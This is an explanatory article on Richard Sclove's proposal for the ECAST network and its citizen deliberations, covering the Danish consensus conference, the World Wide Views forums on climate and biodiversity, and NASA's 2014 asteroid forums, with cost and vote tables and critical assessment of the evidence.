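# Richard Sclove, the ECAST network and its citizen deliberations on science and technology

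## Sclove's proposal and the founding of the ECAST network

The Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology network (ECAST) is a group of American universities, science museums and policy institutes. It brings members of the public together to learn about a question of science or technology policy, debate it and give officials their judgement. The network dates from April 2010, when Richard Sclove proposed it in a report for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington.

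Sclove trained as a nuclear engineer and then as a political scientist at MIT. He founded the Loka Institute, a non-profit that wants research and technology to follow democratically chosen priorities, and his book *Democracy and Technology* won a prize from the American Political Science Association. According to *Richard Sclove*, a biography from the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University, he also initiated the first American consensus conference based on the Danish model in 1997 and helped organise the World Wide Views climate forums in 2009.

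### Technology assessment and the Danish method

Technology assessment (TA) is the study of a technology's wider social, ethical, economic and environmental effects to inform decisions about it. In 1972 the US Congress set up its own expert TA agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), Congress wanted early warning of the probable good and bad effects of new technology when it wrote laws. The OTA produced 755 in-depth reports before Congress defunded it in 1995. ECAST's *Technology Assessment and Public Participation* (2012) attributes the closure to a drive against wasteful spending, the existence of other agencies that might do the work, partisan agendas and thin public support.

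In participatory technology assessment (pTA), lay people learn about an issue, discuss it and give their judgement. Sclove's main model came from the Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament and developed the consensus conference in the late 1980s. *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove, 2010) describes how the Board picks a topic broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy, and appoints a steering committee of mixed interests. The Board then advertises for participants or writes to 2,000 randomly chosen people. Between 100 and 200 people reply, and the Board selects a panel of about 15 who roughly mirror the Danish population and have no special knowledge of the topic or interest in it.

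Over two preparatory weekends, the panel reads background papers and draws up questions. The Board chooses expert witnesses to suit those questions, so the lay members have some say in whom they hear. A four-day public session in the parliament building follows. The experts speak on the first day, face cross-examination on the second, and then leave. The panel writes its report alone, noting where its members agree and disagree. On the last morning, the experts may correct only factual errors in the report, which the panel then presents to the press.

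The report is not binding, but Sclove credits conferences of the late 1980s with influencing Danish laws that limited genetic screening in hiring and insurance and banned food irradiation for everything except dry spices. The researcher Simon Joss interviewed Danish members of parliament and found them generally appreciative; several took conference reports from their office shelves to show him. This is decent evidence that they paid attention to the conferences, though it is harder to trace a law to a panel.

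### What the OTA lacked

Sclove thought the OTA's studies were rigorous, non-partisan and good value. A typical study cost $700,000 to $1.4 million, and the agency could document that a single one had helped the government save more than $500 million. But Sclove disagreed with admirers who, fifteen years after it closed, wanted the same agency back unchanged.

Sclove found five faults in the Office of Technology Assessment. Its reports took about two years, which some members of Congress thought too slow. It gave the impression that policy analysis can be objective, although its analysts chose which values to consider. They routinely considered economic growth and national security, but hardly ever parenting or the power of companies over towns. It treated ethical and social effects unevenly. It usually studied one class of technology at a time, and so missed effects that several produce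 together or that one sets off in a chain. In Sclove's example of a chain, a resident who wanted quiet may buy a power mower because the neighbours' mowers have already ended the quiet. Finally, the office had no way to find out what ordinary people would think once they knew the facts.

Former OTA staff disputed the last charge because their advisory panels had always included stakeholders, meaning representatives of industry, academia and organised groups. Sclove answers by imagining that such a panel had met decades ago to assess home air conditioning, private cars and suburbs without pavements. The union's representative would have asked about wages, the environmentalist about air pollution and the estate agents' representative about zoning, but nobody would have had the job of asking whether neighbours would stop talking to one another.

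It is a good example of a gap, but not evidence that lay people would have filled it. Sclove concedes that most participatory methods, like expert ones, identify interactions between technologies only if the organisers include that question. Lay participation by itself therefore does little to correct the fourth fault.

Sclove has better evidence on how the OTA handled ethics. In 1988 it published a 218-page study of human genome research that confined social and ethical considerations to one 11-page chapter. Nothing of substance from that chapter appeared in the 15-page summary, which was generally all that members of Congress or their staff read. A Danish lay panel reported on the same subject in 1989 and opened with its social concerns. Fourteen of its 15 members wanted a law that would, in most circumstances, ban screening fetuses for conditions such as colour-blindness.

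Sclove makes the same kind of comparison between two American reports from 2006 on biomonitoring, the measurement of industrial chemicals in people's bodies. A lay panel in Boston suggested using the data to stimulate less toxic chemistry, an idea that academic researchers later judged new and important. The parallel expert study by the National Research Council had not considered it. Sclove made both comparisons himself and warns readers that they involve subjective judgement. They make a fair case that lay panels notice different things from experts, but they do not show whether anyone made better decisions as a result.

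### Five reasons for including lay people

Sclove's first reason is that technologies affect everyone and everyone pays for them through taxes and purchases, so people have a democratic right to a say or to effective representation. His second is that lay people state and defend value judgements more readily than experts, who have professional reputations to protect.

The third is that they know things experts do not. Sclove cites the Berger Inquiry of the 1970s, in which a Canadian judge took testimony from nearly 1,000 Inuit and Indian residents about a proposed gas pipeline. Hunters' testimony about sea ice and oil spills enriched even the inquiry's technical findings, and the government rejected the original route. But those witnesses lived in the area the pipeline would affect, and a panel of people picked for having no particular interest in the topic may lack that kind of knowledge.

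The last items on the list are lower cost and greater speed. If a government learns early what people will object to, it can avoid an expensive fight later, and a participatory project takes 2 to 12 months, compared with the OTA's two years. Andrew Maynard, who had recently left the Wilson Center programme that published the report, wrote in *Power to the people* (2010) that he was still struggling to see how asking more people could make anything faster. Sclove replied in the comments the next day that he had meant only the length of the assessment itself. He thought early consultation could sometimes speed up the wider decision too, by sparing a government decades of resistance like that met by radioactive waste. But he acknowledged that this might be impossible to prove, because nobody can observe the same decision without the consultation.

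Even the narrower claim compares unlike things. The OTA's two years went into producing new analysis, while a consensus conference is quick because it uses existing analysis, as Sclove himself explains. He adds that building a network able to run one at many sites can take a year or more. That autumn he published a shorter version of the argument, also titled *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*. There he cited a *Nature* editorial for the claim that pTA "might have helped" the government avoid spending 30 years and $9 billion on the abandoned Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site. That may be true, but it is as untestable as the earlier counterfactual.

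### Harmful, redundant or too costly?

Some members of Congress feared that citizen panels would usurp their authority. Sclove found this hard to take seriously, because the panels only advise, and legislators who talk to lobbyists every day can hardly lose power by listening to well-informed citizens. This seems right, but officials can ignore a panel that only advises. Most of the 16 or more American trials since 1997 had no ties to a policymaking body, and Sclove warns that repeated exercises without any chance of influence could leave participants frustrated or angry. He suggests that an agency that commissions a panel should wait for the results before making its decision, and then respond to them formally.

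Other members thought the practice redundant, since Congress already holds public hearings. Sclove answers that hearings give a voice mainly to experts and organised groups, while open meetings attract whoever is angriest, as the health care town halls of August 2009 had just shown. He writes that the organisers of a consensus conference choose participants at random rather than letting them select themselves. This overstates his case. In his own account of the Danish method, he says that the panel comes from the 5 to 10 per cent of people who answer an invitation and is not a random sample. Balanced selection, balanced briefing and a neutral facilitator make a panel very different from a town hall, but they don't remove self-selection.

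On cost, Sclove collected figures for seven large exercises, four of them pTA projects and three citizen deliberations on other subjects.

| Project | Participants | Length | Total cost | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Wide Views on Global Warming, 2009 | 4,000 in 38 countries | 1 day | $3.5 million | $900 |
| European Citizens' Consultations, 2009 | 1,600 in 27 countries | 3 weekends | $2.9 million | $1,800 |
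| Tomorrow's Europe, 2007 | 362 from 27 countries | 3 days | $2.175 million | $6,000 |
| National Citizens' Technology Forum, US, 2008 | 74 at six sites | 6 days, plus nine online sessions | $500,000 | $6,700 |
| Europolis, 2009 | 348 from 27 countries | 3 days | $3.625 million | $10,400 |
| Typical European consensus conference | 16 from one country | 7–8 days | $290,000 | $18,000 |
| Meeting of Minds, 2005–06 | 126 from nine countries | 10 days | $2.6 million | $23,000 |

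(The last row does not quite add up. A cost of $23,000 a head fits the 2 million euros in Sclove's notes, about $2.9 million at his exchange rate, better than the total he prints.)

Comparing costs per participant favors short events. A consensus conference costs twenty times as much per participant as World Wide Views did, but its participants meet for seven or eight days instead of one, so it costs less than three times as much per participant per day. World Wide Views also relied heavily on volunteers, and with its full planned budget it would have cost closer to $1,100 per participant.

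Sclove estimated that a consensus conference of 24 people would cost $400,000 to $800,000 in the United States, where travel costs more. This range overlaps with the price of an OTA study. He reasons that pTA is a sound investment because OTA studies repaid their cost, and pTA costs about as much and adds different benefits. But all the savings he documents come from OTA studies, and he gives no comparable figure for a lay panel. He also takes the spread of pTA in Europe and elsewhere as a sign that other countries find it worth the money. Yet he reports in an endnote that the Danish Board, which invented the consensus conference, had not held one since 2005 because it found them too expensive after budget cuts and had moved to cheaper formats.

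### Congress or a network

Sclove set five criteria for any new national body. It should:

1. combine citizen participation with expert analysis;
2. have a partly decentralised structure that keeps it quick and cheap;
3. keep trying new methods;
4. stay strictly non-partisan, while laying out rival values openly where people disagree about them;
5. work transparently and publish its results.

Congress could have created such a body fairly easily, at least in principle. It had defunded the OTA in 1995 without repealing the 1972 Act, so a new appropriation with suitable instructions would have been enough. An agency inside Congress would have public standing from the start and could time its studies to the legislative calendar.

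Attempts to restore technology assessment in Congress had repeatedly failed. In 2001 a bill to restore the OTA's funding had 87 co-sponsors but never received a hearing. In 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against a $30 million assessment centre in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency, with 56 Democrats voting against it. Another attempt failed in 2009, when Democrats controlled both chambers. Sclove also expected the staff of a revived OTA to remember what had happened to the last one and avoid experiments.

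A network of independent institutions could be set up without a vote in Congress. It could work for federal agencies, states and cities as well as Congress, choose and frame its own topics, educate the public, and make its mistakes away from partisan attacks. Sclove admitted that it might have to work "somewhat harder" to get officials to consider its results. He judged the network more promising in the short run and hoped that Congress, after seeing it at work, might one day adopt the practice itself.

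### The launch and the founders

The Wilson Center released the report at a briefing on 28 April 2010. People from the White House and Congress attended, according to ECAST's *History*. The Center's press release, *Reinventing Technology Assessment for the 21st Century*, named five founding partners of ECAST: the Center's Science and Technology Innovation Program, the Museum of Science in Boston, Arizona State University, the website ScienceCheerleader and the Loka Institute.

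Sclove divided the work by type of institution. Museums would supply meeting places, public trust and skill in explaining things. Universities would develop methods, evaluate the results and train practitioners. Policy institutes would keep the topics relevant and carry the findings to decision-makers. Three of the founders fitted this plan well. The Boston museum had hosted a World Wide Views forum the year before, Arizona State had coordinated the National Citizens' Technology Forum, and officials already sought out the Wilson Center's work on nanotechnology and synthetic biology. ScienceCheerleader and Loka fitted less neatly and seem to have contributed mainly people and enthusiasm.

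Maynard welcomed the plan as an exciting step but had questions about its legitimacy, sources of funding and ability to make a difference.

Sclove served as author, convener and adviser, and others helped him with the report. Darlene Cavalier, who ran ScienceCheerleader, encouraged him to begin the study and conducted interviews for it in Washington. David Guston of Arizona State reviewed the full text, and Richard Worthington of Pomona College and the Loka Institute commented on a draft. These three and others did most of the work of running the later projects. The others included Mahmud Farooque at Arizona State's consortium, David Sittenfeld at the Boston museum and David Tomblin, then at Virginia Tech. Farooque and Tomblin were co-authors of the network's 2012 report.

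Congress eventually rebuilt some of its own capacity for expert technology assessment. In early 2019 the GAO formed a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which had more than 100 expert staff within two years. When Timothy Persons, one of its directors, presented it as the return of technology assessment to Congress, Sclove responded in a letter, printed in *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* (Issues in Science and Technology, Winter 2021). He agreed that the GAO was well suited to technical analysis. He did not think it could handle social and ethical questions, because that work requires choosing values openly and the team might fear for its reputation for impartiality. He argued that Congress therefore needed a second body, with historians, philosophers and social scientists on its staff, and lay people to give a judgement where experts tend to answer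 that "more study is needed". Sclove signed the letter as a cofounder of ECAST but did not propose the network for the job. He referred readers to his 2010 report for organisational options.

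## World Wide Views in the United States, 2009 and 2012

Most of ECAST's founders had worked together before the network existed. On 26 September 2009, seven months before ECAST launched at the Wilson Center, about 4,000 people in 38 countries spent a day discussing global warming. They met at 44 forums, where they used the same materials and voted on the same questions. The Danish Board of Technology had invented the format, called World Wide Views (WWViews), to tell governments what ordinary people wanted from the UN climate summit in Copenhagen that December. The five American forums were in Atlanta, Boston, Denver, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Richard Worthington coordinated them, and Sclove advised their organisers and was their liaison with the Board.

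The Board said it started the project because governments now settle many environmental and technological questions in international negotiations, which citizens can hardly take part in. It also needed something new to do, because a government hostile to it had nearly closed it in 2002 and its funding shrank in the following years. Agger and colleagues, whom ECAST quotes in its 2012 report, thought the Board would become irrelevant if it stopped innovating.

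### How a forum worked

The method had to be cheap and simple enough for any country to use. The Danish Board of Technology looked for partners in each country who had no bias on climate change, would follow common guidelines and could pay their own costs, according to its report *World Wide Views on Global Warming* (2009). Sponsors helped several partners with these costs, especially in developing countries. Most project managers spent three days in Copenhagen in March 2009 learning to run the forums the same way.

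Each partner then recruited about 100 people who roughly matched the population of the country or region by age, gender, occupation, education and whether they lived in the city or the countryside. Climate scientists and stakeholders could not take part. Participants received a booklet of about 40 pages, based on the UN climate panel's latest assessment and the issues under negotiation. An international scientific board had checked the booklet, and focus groups in different parts of the world had tested it.

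On the day, participants sat at tables of five to eight, each with a trained moderator. They worked through four themes, which were the consequences of climate change, long-term goals, emissions cuts, and who should pay for new technology and adaptation. For each theme, they watched a 5- to 12-minute video that repeated the booklet's main points, discussed it, and voted anonymously on two to four multiple-choice questions. There were 12 questions in all. Then each table wrote one recommendation in its own words, and everyone in the room voted on which recommendations mattered most. Staff put the results on the project's website the same day, so that anyone could compare Uganda with Denmark, or rich countries with poor ones.

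World Wide Views lacked nearly all the features that distinguish a consensus conference. Participants met for one day instead of seven or eight, did not cross-examine anyone and could not change the questions. The timetable for the 2012 round, which ECAST showed at the Wilson Center that December, gave each table 45 minutes to discuss two or three questions, or between two and four and a half minutes of talking per person on each question.

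In exchange, the Board got figures it could compare across countries and a busy negotiator could grasp quickly. This was a reasonable trade for a project aimed at a UN summit, but it made the results depend heavily on who wrote the questions and who took part.

The Board admitted that forums of about 100 people limited the statistical validity of the results, and that many countries had too few participants with little education. It still thought the votes showed general trends, and called them a "leading indicator" of what opinion polls would find once the public had learned more about climate change. But most people will not learn about it through anything like the Board's booklet and a day of moderated discussion, so the prediction does not follow.

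### The votes on climate policy

Large majorities at the forums favoured strong action. Ninety per cent of the American participants, and 91 per cent worldwide, thought it urgent to reach an agreement in Copenhagen. Seventy-one per cent of the Americans and 83 per cent of participants worldwide supported severe or significant penalties for countries that broke the agreement.

The American organisers published more of the US votes in a press release, WWViews' *New Survey Finds Citizens in US and 37 Other Countries Demand More* (2009). Eighty-nine per cent of US participants wanted emissions in 2020 to be 25 to 40 per cent below their 1990 level. The main Senate bill then aimed for 20 per cent below the 2005 level, a much weaker target. Sixty-nine per cent wanted fossil fuels to cost more. China was the main exception to the worldwide agreement. Only 51 per cent of participants there thought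 a deal was urgent, and 45 per cent supported 2020 targets for fast-growing economies such as their own.

Sclove said in the press release that "the people are way ahead of the policymakers". Worthington argued that the results were more accurate than polls, because participants had spent a day considering good information and because no international poll on climate change had covered a dozen of the countries. He was right about the dozen countries, where even a rough picture was better than none, but he claimed too much about accuracy. A poll estimates what a whole population thinks now, while a forum shows what a group of volunteers concludes after a day's discussion. Worthington and his ECAST co-authors made this distinction three years later, but in 2009 the organisers called the forums a "survey" and presented the votes as the demands of "citizens in US".

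### Looking for the negotiators

*Policy Pathways, Policy Networks, and Citizen Deliberation* (2013), by Jason Delborne, Jen Schneider and colleagues, traces what happened to the results in Washington. Four of the five authors had led American forum teams. The organisers listed 63 probable members of the US delegation and also approached elected officials. The press took little notice. In late November, about two weeks before the summit, Sclove briefed White House staff at a meeting that David Rejeski of the Wilson Center had arranged. He used the Board's phrase "leading indicator" to describe the results.

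Some officials doubted the results because they suspected the forums had attracted too many "greens". The 2012 data later supported this suspicion.

When asked in the exit survey why they took part, 87 per cent of participants gave one of the two highest ratings to being involved in decisions on climate change. Sixty-nine per cent said the day had significantly influenced their own opinions, and 92 per cent said they would attend another such event.

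Delborne and colleagues looked for direct influence, meaning that the results had visibly changed an official's position. They knew of no delegate whose position had changed. This is a harsh test, since officials seldom announce that a forum has changed their minds, and the forums may have had effects that nobody knows about. But the project's purpose was to change what governments did, and the researchers, who had organised the forums themselves, had strong reason to look for an example.

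David Guston used more generous criteria in *Evaluating the First U.S. Consensus Conference* (1999), looking for impact on general thinking, on the training of knowledgeable people and on interaction with lay knowledge, as well as on the decision itself. WWViews does better by these criteria, at least on training, because the 2009 forums gave a scattered group of academics and museum staff practice in running the same event together. ECAST grew partly out of that experience.

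Schneider and Delborne also studied the media, in *Seeking the Spotlight* (2011). They advised organisers to put a media professional on the core team and to stage events that journalists might want to cover, because a full day of table discussions makes a poor news story.

The title of the 2013 paper distinguishes a policy pathway, a route from a result to a particular decision, from a policy network, the standing relationships among the officials, experts and organisations that shape a policy. In the next round, the American organisers tried to join the policy network before voting began.

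### ECAST's first large project

On 15 September 2012, about 3,000 people took part in World Wide Views on Biodiversity at 34 forums in 25 countries. The event was meant to inform the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, who were to meet in Hyderabad the next month. ECAST coordinated the American forums.

The round was smaller than the first, mainly because the number of European countries fell from 14 to three. ECAST blamed Europe's financial troubles. The Board was also short of money. The Danish government had decided to stop funding the Board, which had to postpone the event from May while it raised funds.

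The four American forums were each supposed to have 100 participants, but drew 277 in total: 84 in Washington, 75 in Phoenix, 73 in Boston and 45 in Denver. Scientific American's *Citizen Science, Citizen Policy* reported that recruitment "was not easy" and that the Washington organisers had accepted 85 people.

The Board had cut the booklet to 18 pages. It had also dropped the session in which each table's participants wrote recommendations, because the organisers had found it hard to combine the recommendations with the votes in time for Copenhagen. Instead, each country could add a session of its own. The application form now asked whether people belonged to an environmental organisation, because of the worry about "greens".

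ECAST held a launch event in June 2012, where the head of the US delegation to the convention spoke. It also recruited a panel of a dozen experts, from organisations as different as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the American Enterprise Institute, who ranked three proposals for the American session. These contacts later helped the organisers navigate the conference in Hyderabad.

The figures below come from the charts in ECAST's appendix. The developed countries include the United States.

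| Position | US | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about the loss of biodiversity | 85% | 63% | 78% |
| New protected areas should come before existing economic interests | 38% | 30% | 31% |
| The same, unless very important economic aims are at stake | 45% | 50% | 44% |
| A new agreement should create more protected areas on the high seas | 93% | 92% | 90% |
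| All countries should pay for protection in developing ones, and industrialised countries should pay most | 61% | 60% | 71% |
| Users of species collections should share the benefits with the countries of origin, even for specimens collected before the new rules apply | 68% | 61% | 87% |

The last question concerned the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, which requires companies and others who use genetic resources to compensate the countries those resources came from. Rich and poor countries differed most on this question, but a majority in the countries that would have to pay still agreed.

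ECAST thought the votes showed attention to trade-offs rather than a simple wish for more rules. Some of the results support this. When participants chose ways to protect nature in their own country, 87 per cent of Americans picked education and 70 per cent incentives, but only 37 per cent stricter laws. The figures in the appendix do not support another of ECAST's examples. ECAST reports that 48 per cent of Americans wanted to phase out harmful fishing subsidies slowly, and takes this as a sign of concern for the economy. In the appendix, the American figure is 33 per cent, and 55 per cent wanted to end the subsidies quickly, with some help for the fishers.

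### The American session

In the added session, participants first chose from 13 statements about what they might do themselves. Five were reasons to decline, such as being too busy, and no more than 13 per cent of participants chose any one of these. Between 71 and 85 per cent were willing to change their habits, learn more or join in local efforts, and between 34 and 47 per cent were willing to lead such efforts. Ticking a box at the end of a day on biodiversity takes little effort, so these figures are weak evidence of what participants did afterwards.

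The group at each table then wrote a statement for or against a national biodiversity strategy. More than four-fifths of the statements called for education. One group in Washington wanted compulsory food labels showing a product's effect on biodiversity, and one in Boston proposed a trading scheme like the one for carbon. No group rejected a national strategy, though a few individuals did. One dissenter in Boston thought the 50 states had different priorities and needs. A group in Denver opposed joining the treaty because it would be expensive, but still wanted a national policy to have biodiversity taught in schools.

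The question was an odd one for Americans because the convention's parties had promised to draw up national strategies, and the United States was not a party. It had signed the treaty in 1993, but the Senate had never ratified it. Several tables therefore asked the Senate to do so, although nobody in Hyderabad had the power to act on that request.

### Who came

ECAST's analysis of its own participants supports the officials who had been doubtful in 2009. Of the 246 American participants who gave their political orientation, 64 per cent placed themselves left of centre, 24 per cent in the centre and 11 per cent to the right. A Gallup survey that year found 21 per cent of Americans liberal, 35 per cent moderate and 40 per cent conservative. ECAST notes that the gap is smaller by the World Values Survey, which asks about "left" and "right" rather than "liberal" and "conservative", but it is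 large by either measure.

Sixty per cent of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, about twice the national share. Twenty-nine per cent belonged to an environmental organisation, compared with 16 per cent in the World Values Survey. Environmentalists were still overrepresented despite the new question on the application form, partly because they were more likely to turn up. In Phoenix and Washington they were 23 per cent of the people invited and 29 per cent of those who came.

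Education may also have affected the discussion. An observer at one table noted that a man used the words "relative", "efficiency", "capital", "notion" and "displace" within a minute, while two women stopped listening. This was only one table, and in the exit surveys participants at every level of education were satisfied with the day, though the least educated were slightly less so.

ECAST defended the results by arguing that a forum, unlike a poll, is meant to bring different views into contact, and 93 per cent of American participants reported that their table had discussed opposing views. Even if a quarter of the people in a room are environmentalists, most are not. This is a good defence of the conversations and the written recommendations, because an argument can be worth hearing whoever makes it. It is a much weaker defence of the percentages, because their meaning depends on who voted.

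The organisers had not linked votes to political orientation, so they could not weight the figures afterwards as pollsters do. ECAST suggested that a balanced group might not have voted very differently, and pointed out that participants on the right were "more likely" than others to want such events to continue. But on ECAST's own scale, where 1 is the strongest agreement, the right, only about 28 people, averaged 1.35 and everyone else averaged 1.29, so the right agreed very slightly less.

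### What happened in Hyderabad

The convention's secretariat had sat on the project's steering group, a formal link that many citizen forums lack. People at the conference took nearly all of the 3,000 printed copies of the results. The secretariat held a special event on the project. Its executive secretary and Japan's environment minister were among those who called for more such forums.

The parties also mentioned WWViews in a decision. In the advance, unedited copy that ECAST quotes, they call on parties, organisations and stakeholders to "support and contribute to communication initiatives", and give World Wide Views on Biodiversity as an example. They connect such initiatives with the convention's goals on participatory planning and on making biodiversity a mainstream concern. This was more than the organisers achieved in Copenhagen. ECAST read it as official support for participatory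 input, but the parties were recommending a way of communicating. The passage does not mention or adopt any of the citizens' votes, and it contains no instruction to the United States, which had no vote in Hyderabad.

There was little contact with the American delegation. The conference opened on 8 October, 23 days after the forums, and the main message to the delegates was a press release dated 12 October. Two-thirds of the American participants had believed that politicians would use the results in a meaningful way, but there is no evidence that the US delegation did.

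### Six lessons

ECAST drew six lessons from the two rounds:

1. Repeating a forum makes surprising results easier to believe. In both rounds, people in the poorest countries were readier than others to have poor countries carry the burden themselves. In 2012, 22 per cent of them thought developing countries should pay the main part of their own biodiversity protection, compared with 9 per cent in developed countries. Only four of the poorest countries took part that year, so this is still thin evidence.

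2. Participants want to use their own words. Some wrote notes on their ballots, and one in Washington complained that fixed questions and answers "can feel 'leading'". The tables worked hard on their recommendations even though that session came last in a long day.

3. Results need to be credible to outsiders, who ask for independent evaluation. ECAST also proposed inviting fewer environmentalists and left-leaning people than their share of the population, since they are likelier to come, and accepting smaller forums if that made them more balanced. At its next large project, for NASA in 2014, the organisers limited the number of space enthusiasts, as Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues (2015), in *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, report.

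4. Organisers have to spread the results themselves. Journalists had little interest in deliberation, in biodiversity or in anything that happened on a Saturday. ECAST's members tried museum activities, a blog, mock hearings for teenagers and an online version of the American session, which drew only 148 responses.

5. It helps to approach the policy network at the outset. This had produced the expert panel and useful contacts in Hyderabad, though not a known change in anybody's policy.

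6. Numbers need care, because they suggest a precision that a forum cannot have and distract from what it does better than a poll. This was awkward for a method designed to produce comparable numbers. ECAST suggested asking the convention's secretariat, before another round, how much it valued figures compared with what people had to say in their own words.

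## The NASA asteroid forums of 2014

ECAST's next large project began with a request from the government, unlike its work in Hyderabad, where the organisers had taken citizens' votes to negotiators who had not asked for them. NASA paid ECAST to hold forums in Phoenix and Boston in November 2014. It had the dates brought forward so that the results could reach managers who were about to choose between two designs for a space mission.

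### Three days to reply

In 2013 NASA started its Asteroid Initiative, which had two parts. The Asteroid Grand Challenge was an effort to find all asteroids that threaten people and work out what to do about them. The Asteroid Redirect Mission was a plan to bring an asteroid, or a piece of one, into orbit around the moon for astronauts to study.

Jason Kessler, who ran the Grand Challenge, and Mahmud Farooque of ECAST describe how the project began in *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (2023), an oral history published by Issues in Science and Technology. NASA asked outsiders for ideas in the summer of 2013. Most of the request was technical, but Kessler's team had lobbied for a section on partnerships and public participation. ECAST heard about the request by luck. On 8 July, Carole Mabry, an undergraduate intern at ECAST, published a blog post on NASA's public outreach. Some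 readers at NASA then emailed the network about the request, and ECAST had three days to write a reply.

ECAST offered to run a pilot for less than $200,000. According to Tomblin and colleagues, NASA evaluated 402 replies and picked 96 for a workshop, including ECAST's, which was one of 12 on partnership and engagement. NASA invited a full proposal from ECAST in February 2014. Farooque's curriculum vitae lists the award as $196,908, or about $1,060 per participant, close to what World Wide Views would have cost per participant with its full budget. Arizona State University also contributed, so the actual cost per participant was higher.

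NASA chose a cooperative agreement instead of a grant because it wanted a say in the design after making the award. ECAST planned two forums for December. But when Kessler's team briefed colleagues, NASA's leaders asked for an earlier date, because the agency would soon have to choose between two versions of the redirect mission. ECAST moved the forums to 8 and 15 November, which cut its preparation from six months to five. Tomblin and colleagues think another month of preparation would have cleared up some of the confusion participants later showed.

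### Option A and Option B

Under Option A, a robotic spacecraft would catch a whole asteroid about 10 metres across in an inflatable bag. Under Option B, it would land on an asteroid at least ten times as wide, pick up a boulder of 1 to 3 metres with robotic arms, and carry that to the moon instead. The mission's main purpose was to test solar electric propulsion, an economical way of moving heavy cargo to Mars, and both options would do this. NASA's early estimates put both below $1.25 billion.

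Option A could provide the larger sample, but nobody could tell beforehand what the asteroid was made of, and it might be less than half the expected size. The bag might also help clear old satellites from Earth's orbit. With Option B, NASA would know more about what it was getting, but the boulder might not come loose. The same technique could collect samples from the moons of Mars.

Option B also offered a better test of the gravity tractor, a way of protecting the Earth. A spacecraft flies beside an asteroid for years, and its slight gravity gradually pulls the asteroid off course. A boulder on board strengthens the pull by adding mass.

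Engineers could estimate most of these things, but not how much a bigger sample is worth compared with practice for Mars. ECAST therefore thought the choice suited a citizen forum.

### NASA's alarm at the questions

ECAST's social scientists began, as they usually did, with broad questions about the initiative's purpose and context. Kessler's team passed these on to NASA's programme leads, who took them as an attack on the mission. The timing was bad because scientists were divided over the redirect mission and its budget was in dispute. Kessler had to explain that the social scientists "were just asking questions". Shortly before a joint planning meeting in Boston in August, the space press reported criticism of the mission at a scientific conference, and some of the NASA experts stayed away from the meeting.

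ECAST began the Boston meeting with a practice forum on protecting the city's Old North Church from rising seas. This worked well, and by the afternoon the NASA staff were suggesting additions to a draft session on finding asteroids. But ECAST and NASA had agreed to ask participants how to capture an asteroid, not whether to do it. Participants would choose between options A and B, with no option to reject both.

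Leaving the mission's purpose off the agenda was a reasonable concession for access to a decision NASA was still making, but it excluded the question on which the mission was most open to criticism. Taming Complexity's *Why NASA's Asteroid Redirect Mission Failed*, a critical blog post, traces that purpose to a 2012 study by the Keck Institute for Space Studies and argues that the forums came too late to affect it. Tomblin and colleagues themselves recommend that a future forum discuss why people should go to Mars before it discusses how.

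### Recruitment and the day itself

ECAST advertised through newsletters, social media and Craigslist, and offered everyone $100. It asked applicants whether they had attended a launch or a "NASA social", belonged to a space advocacy group, or worked with NASA or on space technology, and gave low priority to those who answered yes. NASA already knew the views of such people, and they might have dominated the table discussions. People with these connections made up no more than 8 per cent of participants at either site.

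There were 286 applicants in Phoenix and 180 in Boston. ECAST confirmed 113 and 106 of them, and planned for at most 80 in each city. Ninety-eight people came in Phoenix, so the organisers had to order more lunches, and 88 came in Boston. (The report's chapter on recruitment has 96 and 87.)

In Boston, 77 per cent of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39 per cent of the state's population, and only 3 per cent were 65 or older, compared with 18 per cent. Tomblin and colleagues therefore overstate the match for Boston when they describe the forums' participants as closely aligned with the two states' populations, apart from a shortage of people who had not finished high school.

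The day opened with a 40-minute planetarium show. Participants then sat at 27 tables of six to eight people, each with a trained facilitator, for two 90-minute sessions in the morning and two one-hour sessions in the afternoon. The format of video, discussion and vote came from World Wide Views, but ECAST added several features. For about 20 minutes in each session, participants could send questions to NASA experts through a web page, and the answers appeared on a screen for the whole room. Participants at each table wrote joint plans or recommendations, and individuals could explain most of their votes in writing. Researchers took notes at eight of the tables all day.

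The notes and written reasons were valuable to NASA. Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues (2021) report in *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* that programme managers used accounts of the table discussions to answer critics who thought participants had not understood the choice. The analysis was limited because one person sorted the written reasons into themes and nobody independently checked the sorting.

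A parallel online forum failed. More than 300 people registered on its website and 70 signed up for the moderated discussions, but only 32 participated actively. ECAST passed the results to NASA but left them out of its analysis.

### Finding asteroids

In the first session, 88 per cent of participants made space telescopes their first choice for finding asteroids, ahead of more ground-based observatories (8 per cent) and the existing system (4 per cent). All 27 tables also preferred space telescopes.

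It is hard to tell how much participants would have paid. The groups at eighteen tables mentioned cost in their plans, but only three asked whether there would be enough money, and none used the figures ECAST had supplied. Those figures were confusing, because the cards on the tables described space telescopes as the most expensive option, at several hundred million dollars each, while the ground network would have cost $50 million a year for several decades. Over 30 years that is $1.5 billion, which may well be more than the price of two telescopes. Participants didn't have to give up anything else to pay for either system, so the vote shows which one they thought best but gives little indication of its priority in a budget.

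### Stopping them

In the second session, participants considered how to respond to an asteroid heading for Earth. They could choose more than one option from civil defence (warning and preparing people on the ground), the gravity tractor, a kinetic impactor (a spacecraft that rams the asteroid) and a nuclear explosion. Everyone voted on the four-year threats, but half of the participants considered each of the 20-year ones. The table shows seven of the ten scenarios.

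| Threat | Civil defence | Gravity tractor | Kinetic impactor | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–100 m, in 4 years, 75% chance of impact | 76% | not offered | 67% | 57% |
| The same, 25% chance | 72% | not offered | 62% | 41% |
| 500 m–1 km, in 4 years, 75% chance | 61% | not offered | 42% | 86% |
| Continental damage, in 20 years, 50% chance | 43% | 48% | 60% | 73% |
| The same, 10% chance | 44% | 43% | 49% | 41% |
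| Global damage, in 20 years, 10% chance | 40% | 26% | 48% | 70% |
| The same, in 50–100 years | 24% | 40% | 43% | 39% |

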